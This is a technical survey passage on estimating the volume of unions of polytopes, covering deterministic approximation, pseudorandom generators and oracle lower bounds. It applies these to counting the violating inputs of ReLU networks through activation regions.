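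The inputs also suited ttc well. They were already unions of a few heavily overlapping polytopes, so converting them to DNF never took more than 1.2 seconds, and methods that need disjoint pieces were at a disadvantage. Shaw and colleagues left out SMT-LIB, the standard collection of SMT formulas, because many of its formulas have extremely thin solution sets, with widths such as 10^−7, which SharpSMT treats as having volume zero. The tests show that keeping overlaps can save a great deal of work, but not how well ttc handles formulas from real applications. The tests also left out the method of Abboud and colleagues, whose public prototype gave inconsistent volumes on some inputs.

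The proof that ttc is accurate doesn't apply to the program that produced these results. The proof assumes samples whose density is close to uniform at every point, but the known guarantees for hit-and-run bound only the total variation distance from uniform, and only after about 10^10·d² steps. Shaw and colleagues write that ttc takes d steps per sample, which in 20 dimensions is 20 steps instead of 4 × 10^12. The volume estimates also lack the guarantee that the proof assumes, because the program stops when its estimate appears to have settled.

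Some evidence suggests that short walks are often good enough. *Approximate Integer Solution Counts over Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (2023) cites numerical studies in which d steps produced nearly uniform points in polytopes with dozens of dimensions. That paper uses a variant of hit-and-run that moves only parallel to the axes.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for inputs on which ttc does worse. They set the walk length to 1000·d, which they describe as the original implementation's setting, although Shaw and colleagues report d. They tested 26 unions of axis-parallel boxes, some of them very thin, and 20 sunflowers with different numbers of petals. The error tended to rise with R/r for the boxes and with the number of petals for the sunflowers, and it exceeded the 20% target on some inputs.

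These results show that no walk length that depends only on the dimension is safe for every input. They don't show how much of the error comes from the samples, because ttc's volume estimates also have no guarantee, and volume is harder to estimate for thin bodies. Also, ttc didn't fail as badly as the worst case allows, because hit-and-run still visits the petals, even if too rarely. The paper reports no tests of Alpona.

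How thin a polytope is depends partly on the coordinates. A 1,000 by 1 box has R/r ≈ 1,000, but shrinking its long side to 1 gives a square with R/r ≈ 1.4, and stretching the square back turns uniform points in it into uniform points in the box. For any convex body, some linear change of coordinates brings R/r down to at most d. Each polytope in a union can have its own change of coordinates, because the algorithm needs only the polytope's volume and points from it. Changing coordinates makes short walks more reliable on thin polytopes, but it doesn't help with sunflowers, where many small errors add up.

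## Approximation without randomness

Random sampling estimates the volume of a union of boxes quickly, but each run has some chance of missing the required accuracy, which a deterministic algorithm would guarantee. In a fixed dimension, exact deterministic algorithms run in polynomial time. When the dimension d grows with the input, pseudorandom generators yield deterministic algorithms that achieve any fixed relative error in slightly more than polynomial time. No deterministic polynomial-time algorithm seems to be known for this case, even for approximating the volume within a constant factor.

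A crude estimate is easy. If L is the volume of the largest piece, then

L ≤ U ≤ V ≤ n·L.

Both L and V are therefore within a factor n of U, and their geometric mean √(L·V) is within a factor √n. For the boxes A, B and C of the running example, L = 8 and V = 20, so their geometric mean is about 12.6, close to the true area of 13. Bounds computed from the intersections of up to t pieces are closer together, but for fixed t the gap between them still grows with n.

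### Absolute and relative error

Many deterministic methods guarantee only that the additive error is at most a fixed fraction ε of the surrounding box's volume. This guarantee can be useless in high dimensions. For example, the box [0, 1/2]^d fills only 2^−d of the unit cube, so for d = 30 an algorithm with an additive error of 0.01 may return 0, which is the volume of an empty union.

For a union given piece by piece, one can avoid this problem by measuring the error inside each piece instead. Let q_i be the fraction of P_i that earlier pieces cover. Then

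U = Σ |P_i|·(1 − q_i).

For A, B and C, the fractions are 0, 1/2 and 3/4, so U = 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. If the estimate of each q_i has additive error at most ε/n, the total error is at most ε·V/n ≤ ε·U, so the estimate of U has relative error at most ε. This reduction works for boxes because stretching P_i into a unit cube turns the parts of the earlier boxes inside it into boxes. *DNF Sparsification and a Faster Deterministic Counting Algorithm* (Gopalan, Meka and Reingold, 2012) traces the corresponding reduction for DNF formulas to Karp and Luby.

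### The open question for boxes

Bringmann and Friedrich left open whether a deterministic algorithm can approximate Klee's measure problem within some constant factor in time polynomial in n and d. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an answer. The recent algorithms by Bringmann and colleagues for boxes and by Burkhardt and colleagues for DNF formulas are randomized.

An algorithm that approximates U within some constant factor C would give one for every constant factor above 1. The product of k copies of the union, which is the set of all lists of k points from the union, is itself a union of n^k boxes in k·d dimensions, with volume U^k. Approximating U^k within a factor C and taking the k-th root gives U within a factor C^{1/k}. For C = 2, eight copies are enough to reach a factor of 1.1. With 100 boxes, the product then has 10^16 boxes, but the number of boxes, n^k,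 is polynomial in n for fixed k. The trivial factor n doesn't improve in this way, because it becomes n^k for the product, and the k-th root is n again.

There is good reason to expect that a deterministic algorithm can approximate these volumes in polynomial time. In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that, if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, deterministic algorithms can simulate randomized ones with a polynomial slowdown. To estimate a volume, one would run the randomized algorithm on polynomially many fixed strings of bits and take the median result. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption about circuits, but nobody has proved it. Researchers in deterministic counting have tried to do without it, mainly for DNF formulas. Each term of a DNF formula corresponds to a box in the unit cube with sides of length 1/2 or 1,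 so any algorithm for unions of boxes would also solve the DNF case.

### A fixed set of test points

Suppose we draw s random assignments once and reuse them for every formula. For a single formula, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an additive error above ε to 2e^{−2sε²}. There are at most 3^{dn} DNF formulas with n terms in d variables, since each term contains a variable, its negation or neither. So if

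s > (dn·ln 3 + ln 2)/(2ε²),

some set of s assignments is accurate for all of these formulas at once. For d = n = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 55 million assignments are enough, out of 10^30. But the argument gives no fast way to find such a set.

A pseudorandom generator is an explicit function that turns each seed of r bits into an assignment of d bits. It fools a formula if the share of seeds that produce a satisfying assignment is within ε of the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Trying all 2^r seeds therefore estimates the latter share with additive error at most ε, and takes polynomial time if r is of order log(nd/ε).

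A set of assignments can give the exact share for every term and still give the wrong share for the whole formula. The four assignments 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain each combination of values for any two variables exactly once, so they give the exact share for every term with at most two variables. But the formula (x ∧ y) ∨ (y ∧ z) ∨ (x ∧ z) is true for half of the eight possible assignments and for three of these four. The difference arises because the set leaves out 111, the only assignment where the terms overlap.

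The best generator for DNF formulas that Gopalan and colleagues cite, by Anindya De and others, has a seed length of about log²(nd/ε). Trying all seeds takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of a logarithm. This is fast enough in theory to allow the error ε/n that the reduction to relative error needs, but it is useless in practice. For 1,000 variables, 1,000 terms and an error of 1/3,000, log₂²(nd/ε) is about 991. Even ignoring constant factors, that means trying 2^991 seeds, compared with 2^1000 assignments.

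### A faster algorithm that reads the formula

An algorithm can save time by adapting the test points to the formula. Michael Luby and Boban Veličković did this in 1991, and Gopalan and colleagues sped up their method two decades later. The new version takes four steps:

1. Discard every term that fixes more than w = log₂(n/ε) variables. Each is true for less than a fraction ε/n of all assignments, so this loses at most ε in total.
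2. Distribute the variables over t buckets with a hash function, and discard every term that has too many variables in one bucket.
3. Fill each bucket from its own seed, using a generator for narrow formulas, and compute the share of all seed combinations that satisfy the remaining formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hash function in a small family, and return the largest share.

Splitting the variables into buckets shortens the seed. A generator for terms of width w needs a seed of about w² bits, so t buckets, each with w/t variables of each term, need only t·(w/t)² = w²/t bits in total. The buckets can also be filled separately with little error. If the bits in all other buckets are fixed, the remaining formula is narrow and uses only the variables of one bucket, so the generator fools it. Replacing true random bits with generated ones, one bucket at a time, therefore adds only a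 small error per bucket. Step 4 takes the largest share because discarding terms can never raise the share, and for an average hash function it lowers the share by at most ε.

The main new result is the generator for narrow formulas, which relies on sunflowers, groups of terms that have no variables in common outside a shared core. An example is the 50 terms x ∧ y_i ∧ z_i. When x is true, all of them fail with probability (3/4)^50, or about 6 × 10^−7, so replacing the whole group with the single term x makes the formula true only slightly more often. Dropping one of the 50 terms makes it true only slightly less often. Every narrow formula with enough terms contains a sunflower or something close to one, so repeating these two operations gives short upper and lower bounds on the formula, each with at most (w·log(1/ε))^{O(w)} terms, however long the original was. A generator that fools both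 bounds must also fool the original formula.

The next table assumes that n is polynomial in d.

| Method | Additive error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Luby and Veličković | constant | d^{exp(O(√(log log d)))} |
| Gopalan and colleagues | 1/polylog(d) | d^{Õ(log log d)} |
| Trying all seeds of De's generator | 1/poly(d) | d^{Õ(log d)} |

The improvement in the second row disappears when the error has to be relative. The exponent in the running time of Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm also contains log(1/ε), and replacing ε by ε/n makes the exponent about log n, as in the last row. *Deterministic search for CNF satisfying assignments in almost polynomial time* (2018) has the same difficulty with a different problem. One can find a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time and recounting, but the counts need an additive error of about ε/(4d), and the counting algorithm is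 too slow at that accuracy.

Since then, most progress has been on other classes of formulas and circuits. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) still uses the 2012 generator for narrow formulas. *Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials* (Chattopadhyay, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) constructs generators with polylogarithmic seeds for constant-depth circuits that can also count modulo a fixed prime power. The best earlier seeds for such circuits were almost as long as the input. DNF formulas are a special case of these circuits, but they already had seeds of about log² length, so the result doesn't speed up DNF counting.

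### What carries over to boxes

Dividing each axis of the d-dimensional unit cube into M equal steps gives a grid. A box whose limits lie on this grid becomes a combinatorial rectangle, a product of d sets of grid values. A point set has discrepancy ε against rectangles if the share of its points in every rectangle is within ε of the rectangle's volume. A full grid has this property but is far too large, since even two values per axis give about 10^30 points in 100 dimensions.

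Researchers know how to construct much smaller sets. *Better Pseudorandom Generators from Milder Pseudorandom Restrictions* (2012) reduced the seed length to Õ(log d + log M + log(1/ε)), and *On Low Discrepancy Samplings in Product Spaces of Motion Groups* (2014) restates the result as a point set slightly larger than polynomial. By 2015 the best seed length was log(dM/ε)·log log(dM/ε), up to a constant, according to *Pseudorandomness via the discrete Fourier transform*. In *Explicit Min-wise Hash Families with Optimal Size* (2025), the number of points is polynomial in d and M, and the error is 2^{−C·log(dM)/log log(dM)} for any chosen constant C. With d = M = 1,024 and C = 1, the error is about 4%.

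These sets measure single boxes, whose volumes are easy to compute anyway. For a union, inclusion–exclusion can turn an error of ε per box into as much as (2^n − 1)·ε. For example, the four assignments above are wrong by at most 1/8 on any single term but by 1/4 on the union of three. If the union can be cut into r disjoint boxes, the error is at most r·ε, and the algorithm doesn't need to find these boxes. But r can be exponential, as in the example with 2n dimensions.

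Generators for circuits do better because they handle the whole union at once. Write each coordinate in binary with b digits. Comparing it with a fixed limit then takes a short CNF formula. With three digits, for example, x < 5 means

(¬x_1 ∨ ¬x_2) ∧ (¬x_1 ∨ x_2 ∨ ¬x_3).

A box is an AND of such comparisons, so it is also a CNF formula. The union is an OR of n of these formulas, which makes it a circuit with three layers and polynomial size. In 1991, Noam Nisan constructed a generator with polylogarithmic seeds for all circuits of constant depth. Rounding the limits to b binary digits changes the covered share of the cube by at most 2dn·2^−b, so 41 binary digits are enough for n = d = 1,000 and an error of one millionth.

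Applying this inside each box, with additive error ε/n, approximates the volume of the union within a factor 1 ± ε in deterministic quasi-polynomial time. Bringmann and Friedrich's question is therefore whether the time can be reduced to polynomial. As with DNF formulas, the quasi-polynomial algorithm has no practical value.

### One convex body is already too hard for an oracle

For unions of polytopes, the first obstacle is approximating the volume of a single polytope. Elekes (1986), in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume*, proved that if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can only test whether points belong to a convex body, its relative error is exponentially large on some body.

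To see why, suppose the algorithm tests N points when run on the unit ball, and let C be the convex hull of the tested points that lie in the ball. All N answers are the same for C as for the ball, so the algorithm returns the same estimate for both. But C has a much smaller volume in high dimensions, because it is covered by small balls, one for each corner x_i of C, whose diameters are the segments from the centre of the unit ball to x_i. To prove this, suppose a point z lies outside all the small balls, so that z·x_i < |z|² for every i. If z were in C, it would be a weighted average of the corners, and averaging the inequalities would give |z|² < |z|², which is impossible. The small balls have radius at most 1/2, so the volume of C is at most N/2^d times that of the unit ball. In 100 dimensions, after a billion tests, the two volumes differ by a factor of at least 10^21, so the estimate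 is wrong by a factor of more than 10^10 for at least one of them.

In *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, Bárány and Füredi (1987) strengthened this by also considering bodies larger than the ball. If the algorithm learns only where the coordinate axes leave the body and which planes touch it there, the answers for the ball also fit the cube [−1, 1]^d, with volume 2^d, and the convex hull of the 2d points at distance 1 on the axes, with volume 2^d/d!. For d = 20, the two volumes differ by a factor of 2.4 × 10^18. Even if the algorithm tests polynomially many directions, the ratio between its upper and lower bounds is still at least (cd/log d)^d for some body, where c is a constant. This bound is nearly the best possible, since an algorithm by Lovász achieves a ratio of d^d for bodies that are symmetric about a point.

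Both proofs construct the body based on which points the algorithm tests. A randomized algorithm's tests aren't known in advance, which is why the random-walk methods can succeed with the same oracle.

### Polytopes given by inequalities

The bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that reads a polytope's inequalities, because these determine the polytope completely. But *Deterministically approximating the volume of a Kostka polytope* (Narayanan and Srivastava, 2025) reports that the best factor known for a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm on arbitrary polytopes is still e^{O(d log d)}, the same as with an oracle. It is an open problem whether any such algorithm achieves a factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. Estimating the volume of a union by the sum of the individual volumes would multiply the approximation factor by up to n.

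The volumes of some special classes of polytopes are easier to approximate. Narayanan and Srivastava study polytopes of triangular arrays of numbers that arise in random matrix theory. For arrays with k rows, the dimension is of order k², and their approximation factor is only e^{O(k log k)} under suitable conditions on the input.

Gunluk achieves any relative error ε, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, for a unit cube cut by a fixed number of constraints of the form

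f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d) ≤ b,

where every f_j is nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex. The algorithm enlarges the body and approximately counts the points with whole-number coordinates in it, without listing them. The count is close to the volume if the enlarged body extends far enough along every axis. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, about two million grid steps are enough. For n such bodies, adding the estimated volumes gives the union within a factor of about n.

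The method doesn't extend to linear inequalities with coefficients of both signs. Gunluk shows that for these, even approximating the number of whole-number points is NP-hard in general. This rules out counting such points as a general way to find the volume, but it doesn't show that the volume itself is hard to approximate.

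## The violating inputs of a ReLU network as a union of polytopes

The first task is to derive a list of polytopes from the ReLU network's weights. If the property is a single linear condition on the output, the polytopes are disjoint and the violating volume is the sum of their volumes. The polytopes overlap when an input can violate the property in more than one way, which can happen in a classifier with as few as three classes.

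### From an activation pattern to a polytope

Layer i of a network takes the outputs z_{i−1} of the layer before it, starting with z_0 = x, and computes

s_i = W_i·z_{i−1} + b_i and z_i = max(0, s_i),

where W_i is a matrix of weights, b_i is a vector of constants, and the maximum applies to each neuron separately. Now fix an activation pattern, and let D_i be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer i that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For inputs with this pattern, z_i = D_i·s_i, so

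s_1 = W_1·x + b_1,

s_2 = W_2·D_1·(W_1·x + b_1) + b_2,

and so on. These formulas are affine in x and give one inequality per neuron: its entry must be positive if the neuron is on, and zero or negative if it is off.

These N inequalities describe exactly the inputs with the chosen pattern. Stargalla and colleagues prove this layer by layer. The formula for s_1 holds for every input, so the first layer's inequalities select exactly the inputs with the chosen first-layer pattern. The formula for s_2 holds for those inputs, so the same argument applies to the second layer and each later one. If no input has the chosen pattern, the region is empty.

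A linear condition on the output adds one more inequality. When a network has several outputs, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) folds the linear condition on them into the last layer, which leaves a single output to compare with zero. A box-shaped domain adds 2d inequalities, so each polytope has at most N + 2d + 1 inequalities.

Regions with different patterns are disjoint, but their closures can share boundary points. At the first neuron where two patterns differ, both give the same formula for s, but one requires s > 0 and the other requires s ≤ 0. The closures can therefore meet only where s = 0, which is usually a piece of a hyperplane and so has zero volume.

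### A network with two neurons

Take the domain [−1,1] × [−1,1], with area 4, and two neurons h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2). An input violates the property if h1 + h2 > 1/2.

| Neurons on | Output h1 + h2 | Violating inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 > 1/2 | 7/8 |
| h1 only | x1 | x1 > 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h2 only | x2 | x2 > 1/2 | 1/2 |
| neither | 0 | none | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.875 |

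In the first row, the region is a unit square, and the safe part is a triangle with two sides of length 1/2 and area 1/8. The violating set fills 1.875/4, or about 47%, of the domain. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls this share the violation rate.

### A neuron that is zero throughout a region

Suppose a second layer has a neuron t = ReLU(h1 − h2). The difference h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2 where both h1 and h2 are on, x1 where only h1 is on, −x2 where only h2 is on, and 0 where neither is. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe the boundary between on and off in a deeper layer as a bent hyperplane. For t, this boundary runs along the diagonal of the upper right quadrant and ends at the origin. In the lower left quadrant the difference is zero everywhere, so t has no boundary there, and whether it counts as on or off depends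 on how one treats zero.

| Neuron is on if | Neuron is off if | Sum of the regions' areas |
|---|---|---|
| s > 0 | s ≤ 0 | 4 |
| s > 0 | s < 0 | 3 |
| s ≥ 0 | s ≤ 0 | 5 |

Only the first convention gives the correct area of the domain. Stargalla and colleagues use it, and *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) proves that each full-dimensional region then has its own pattern. Hanin and Rolnick use the second, which leaves the lower left quadrant out of every region. The third, from *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), puts that quadrant in two regions, so a sum over regions would count any violations there twice.

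This case isn't a rare coincidence in networks without constants b_i. A neuron that receives only zeros from the previous layer has s = 0 whatever its weights are, so small changes to the weights don't help. If t had a nonzero constant, s would equal that constant throughout the quadrant, and its sign would determine whether t is active there. Hanin and Rolnick's main theorem assumes that the constants are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, so the problem has probability zero in that setting.

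Volume software usually works with closed polytopes, which amounts to the third convention. A program can avoid the double count by checking whether every coefficient in the formula for s, including the constant, is zero. If so, it should keep only one of the two cases, and it can keep either because t outputs zero in both.

The output can cause the same problem. The condition h1 + h2 > 0 holds on an area of 3, but h1 + h2 ≥ 0 holds on the full area of 4, because the output is exactly zero on a whole quadrant. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, exclude such cases when they prove that their algorithm always finishes. They point out that moving the threshold slightly avoids these cases, since a network has only finitely many flat regions.

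### Two rivals and an area counted twice

Suppose the same two neurons belong to a classifier. The correct class always scores 1/2, and two rival classes score h1 and h2. The classifier errs if some rival scores more than 1/2, so the violating set is

h1 > 1/2 or h2 > 1/2.

Each activation region now produces two violating polytopes, one per rival. In the region where both neurons are on, the polytopes are the right and upper halves of the unit square, each with area 1/2. The two regions with one neuron on add 1/2 each, so the areas sum to 2. But both rivals score higher than the correct class on the square [1/2, 1] × [1/2, 1]. The sum counts that square's area of 1/4 twice, so the true area is 1.75.

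The activation regions are still disjoint, but polytopes can overlap within a single region because the violation is an OR of two linear conditions. An AND would not create overlap, since it only adds inequalities to the same polytope.

There are several ways to correct the sum, and all of them give 3/4 for the upper right quadrant:

| Method | Areas in the upper right quadrant | Volumes per region with K rivals |
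|---|---|---|
| Split by the leading rival | 3/8 + 3/8 | K |
| Split by the first rival that beats the correct class | 1/2 + 1/4 | K |
| Split by which rivals beat it and which don't | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 | up to 2^K − 1 |
| Subtract the safe polytope from the region | 1 − 1/4 | 2 |

Splitting by the leading rival requires that rival j beats the correct class and scores at least as high as every other rival. For the first rival this is x1 > 1/2 and x1 ≥ x2, a trapezoid of area 3/8. The leading rival is the class that the network predicts, so this method sorts errors by predicted class. For example, in the parking task of Zhang and colleagues, a network with 20 hidden neurons assigns points of a square to one of four parking lots. The exact input sets for the four lots consist of 10, 20, 7 and 15 polytopes. The points not assigned to the first lot therefore form 42 polytopes, which can overlap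 only where scores tie.

Ties matter if two rivals have the same score throughout a region. If the correct class scored −1/2 instead of 1/2, both rivals would beat it in the lower left quadrant with equal scores of 0, and both would count as leading. Assigning ties to the lower-numbered rival ensures that only one counts as leading.

The second row comes from applying the set-difference algorithm to the region and its safe polytope. The third resembles a technique from weighted model integration. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) explains that each assignment of true or false to the formula's conditions gives a convex region, disjoint from the others. Its method gets fewer pieces by using partial assignments, which leave some conditions unassigned. Here, leaving the second rival's condition unassigned once the first rival has won turns the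 third row into the second.

The method in the last row requires the fewest volume computations. The regions fill the domain, so we can measure one safe polytope per region and subtract the total from the area of the domain. The safe areas are 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the violating area is 4 − 2.25 = 1.75. This works well with exact volumes, but when violations are rare it works poorly with estimates, because subtraction magnifies their relative errors.

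One can also build the split into the network. Since

max(h1, h2) = h2 + ReLU(h1 − h2) = h2 + t,

adding the neuron t turns "some rival wins" into a single condition, h2 + t > 1/2. The boundary of t cuts the upper right quadrant along its diagonal, so the activation regions of the larger network produce the split by leading rival automatically. K rivals need K − 1 comparisons of this kind. Boetius and colleagues allow minimum and maximum directly in the conditions they verify, which saves the user from rewriting the network.

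### Other sources of overlap

Verification often covers only small neighbourhoods of known inputs. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes an experiment that places a cube around each of 3,400 sentences, represented as points in 30 dimensions. Each cube has sides of 0.1 and therefore a volume of 10^−30. The volumes add up to 3.4 × 10^−27, which is only an upper bound on the volume of the union because the cubes can overlap.

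Two such cubes overlap if their centres differ by less than 0.1 in every coordinate. A difference of 0.01 in each coordinate reduces the shared part to 0.9^30 of a cube, or about 4%, so most of the double counting would come from near-duplicate sentences. One can measure the violations in the union by using the depth estimator and counting only the violating points.

Some methods compute the set of outputs a network can produce. For each combination of positive and negative inputs to a layer, *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) sets the negative coordinates to zero. It then takes the union of the resulting sets. Inputs with different signs can produce the same output, so these sets may overlap.

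In the two-neuron network, h1 + h2 ranges over an interval of length 2 where both neurons are on, an interval of length 1 in each of the two regions where only one is on, and a single point where neither is on. These output sets overlap, so their lengths add up to 4 even though the possible outputs form the interval [0, 2]. The input regions that produce them do not overlap. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that a program can map a set of outputs back to a union of input polytopes if it records which input region produced each output set. For outputs above 1/2, this gives the three polytopes with total area 1.875.

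**Over-approximated regions.** To avoid listing every pattern, many verifiers split on only some neurons and enclose the others between linear bounds. On [−1, 1], for example, ReLU(x) lies between x and (x + 1)/2. Without splitting on h1 or h2, one therefore knows that

x1 − (x2 + 1)/2 ≤ h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2 − x2.

If the algorithm splits on t, the "on" branch includes every point whose upper bound is at least zero, and the "off" branch includes every point whose lower bound is negative. Each branch has area 3, while the true areas are 1.5 and 2.5. The branches overlap in a strip of area 2, which is half the domain.

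Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of this strip the uncertainty level of the neuron. Their algorithm adds up the branches' upper bounds, which can count the strip twice, and separately adds up their lower bounds, which leave it out. Both totals remain valid bounds, but the gap between them grows. One of their two strategies always splits the earliest undecided layer first. In the example, it would split on h1 and h2 before t, which would eliminate the strip.

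Their second strategy allows a strip with probability up to 0.01 if splitting on the neuron is expected to tighten the bounds on the output. On a fully connected image classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, the first strategy settled all test cases within two minutes each, and the second settled 87%. On a convolutional network with 32 channels, the first settled 53% and the second 83%. Accepting a little overlap can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to better splits.

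Zhang and colleagues also split on neurons, but they separate the two branches with a single plane between the lower and upper bounds. Their polytopes are therefore disjoint even where the bounds are loose.

**Several properties at once.** The violation rates of separate properties don't add up to the share of inputs that violate at least one. In the two-neuron network, h1 + h2 > 1/2 holds on an area of 1.875 and h1 > 1/2 on an area of 1. The first set contains the second, so their union has area 1.875, not 2.875. The repairs for rival classes also work here, with properties in place of rivals. Boetius and colleagues write a property as g ≥ 0 for some function g, so two properties both hold exactly when min(g_1, g_2) ≥ 0.

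### Methods that always split the input domain

An algorithm avoids overlap if it cuts the domain itself into pieces and decides whether each piece is safe. If two rival classes both outscore the correct one on a piece, the algorithm marks that piece as violating and counts its volume once.

Boetius and colleagues do this with boxes. Their algorithm computes bounds on the output over a box, sets the box aside if the bounds prove it safe or violating, and otherwise cuts it in two. For the condition h1 + h2 > 1/2, cutting the domain into 16 squares of side 1/2 gives:

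- 7 squares that violate the property, apart from boundary points, with area 1.75
- 8 safe squares, with area 2
- 1 undecided square, [0, 1/2] × [0, 1/2], with area 0.25

The violating area is therefore between 1.75 and 2. Cutting the undecided square into four narrows the range to between 1.8125 and 1.9375. Boxes never fit the slanted boundary exactly, but computing their volumes takes only multiplication, and the bounds are guaranteed.

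According to Boetius and colleagues, the earlier verifiers FairSquare and ProVe_SLR also divide the input space into boxes, while SpaceScanner and a method by Borca-Tasciuc and others use disjoint polytopes. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe, which adds up the parts of the domain that contain violating inputs. In the example with 16 squares, that would give the upper bound of 2. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) also uses boxes but tests them by sampling, so its guarantee that nearly all of a box is safe holds only with a stated probability. Zhang and colleagues offer cuts along the input axes as an alternative to splitting on neurons.

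Splitting boxes takes much more computation as the dimension grows. Halving the side length of the boxes along a slanted boundary doubles the number of undecided boxes in the plane, but multiplies it by about 16 in five dimensions and by about 5 × 10^8 in thirty. Wang and Tsiotras compared their neuron-splitting algorithm with the box method of Boetius and colleagues, again with two minutes per case. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the box method settled 92% of cases and neuron splitting at most 48%. On language networks with 30 inputs, the box method settled 42% and neuron splitting more than 99%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities of their branches by sampling, so their results hold with high confidence rather than certainty.

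## The number of activation regions and the cost of summing their volumes

Once a network's violating polytopes are disjoint, their total volume is the sum of their individual volumes. Computing this sum requires a list of the polytopes, which must be computed from the network's weights. The list is short enough to compute for small networks with few inputs. In general it can be exponentially long, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the violating volume within any factor.

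### One layer and several

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a hyperplane, so the activation regions are the cells of an arrangement of N hyperplanes. By Buck's formula there are at most

Σ_{j=0}^{d} (N choose j)

regions, and for almost all weights there are exactly that many. Fifty neurons make 1,276 regions in two dimensions, 2,369,936 in five and about 1.3 × 10^10 in ten. If d is at least N, all 2^N patterns occur.

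In a deeper network, one neuron can switch many times along a straight line. Take the function

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the right half. Applying f twice gives two such peaks, and applying it 25 times gives 2^24. These 25 layers of two neurons divide the interval into 2^25 regions, or about 34 million, while a single layer of 50 neurons makes at most 51. Suppose an output above 1/2 is a violation. Each region then contains one violating interval of length 2^−26, and the total is exactly 1/2. The sum has 34 million terms, although a hundred random inputs would estimate it with a standard error of only 0.05.

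In 2014 Guido Montúfar and colleagues used folding in d dimensions to construct deep networks with very many regions. If layer i has N_i neurons, every layer except the last multiplies the number of regions by at least ⌊N_i/d⌋^d. Assuming that each layer cuts every existing region into as many parts as its hyperplanes allow gives an upper bound, which is the product of the one-layer formulas. The table compares the two bounds for 50 neurons.

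| Inputs d | One layer of 50 | Five layers of 10, maximum is at least | Five layers of 10, maximum is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 2.2 × 10^7 | 5.5 × 10^8 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 6.7 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^14 |

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) tightened the upper bound for networks with many inputs. If only k neurons of a layer are on throughout a region, the layer maps that region to a set of dimension at most k, so later layers can cut the region into no more parts than they could cut a k-dimensional space. For ten inputs and five layers of ten neurons, this lowers the bound from 2^50 to about 1.3 × 10^14. It also follows that when the number of inputs d is at least the total number of neurons N, a deep network can't have as many regions as one layer with the same number of neurons can.

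### Counts in random and trained networks

Ordinary networks come nowhere near these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick proved that if the weights and constants are random and N is at least d, a large cube contains on average at most

(T·N)^d/d!

regions per unit of volume. T depends on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and on how concentrated the constants are, but the bound has no separate factor for depth. The folding example escapes it because the slope doubles with every layer and every constant has exactly the right value. Random weights are unlikely to produce that combination.

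Training doesn't seem to change the number of activation regions much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the number of neurons (1,800 for three layers of 20), and changed little over 20 passes through the data. Each count covers only a two-dimensional slice of the input space, so it is weak evidence of the total number of regions in hundreds of dimensions.

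In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained smaller networks to separate three clusters of points and listed every region in the input space. The table gives their mean counts for networks with five inputs and layers of 16 neurons, along with the two formulas.

| Hidden layers | Neurons N | Regions found | One layer of N neurons | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
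| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.7 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 48 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 3.3 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10^15 |

The one-layer formula is within a factor of 1.7 of every count, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb for small trained networks. But it grows like N^d, and it gives about 1.5 × 10^12 regions for a network with 128 neurons that predicts house prices from eight inputs. Gaines and Bi stopped searching that network after 8 million regions, which would be about five in every million if the estimate is right.

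### Listing the regions

The search for activation regions starts from the activation pattern of any input. For each neuron, it solves a linear program to check whether the neuron's inequality forms a facet of the current region. If it does, switching that neuron gives the pattern of the region on the other side. The search continues until it finds no new patterns.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the same kind of search within a bounded domain, assuming that two neurons never switch on the same facet. This assumption fails in the earlier network with neurons h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2) and t = ReLU(h1 − h2), where moving from the lower right quadrant to the lower left turns off h1 and t together. A program that switches one neuron at a time can't make that step, though here it can still reach the lower left quadrant from the upper left.

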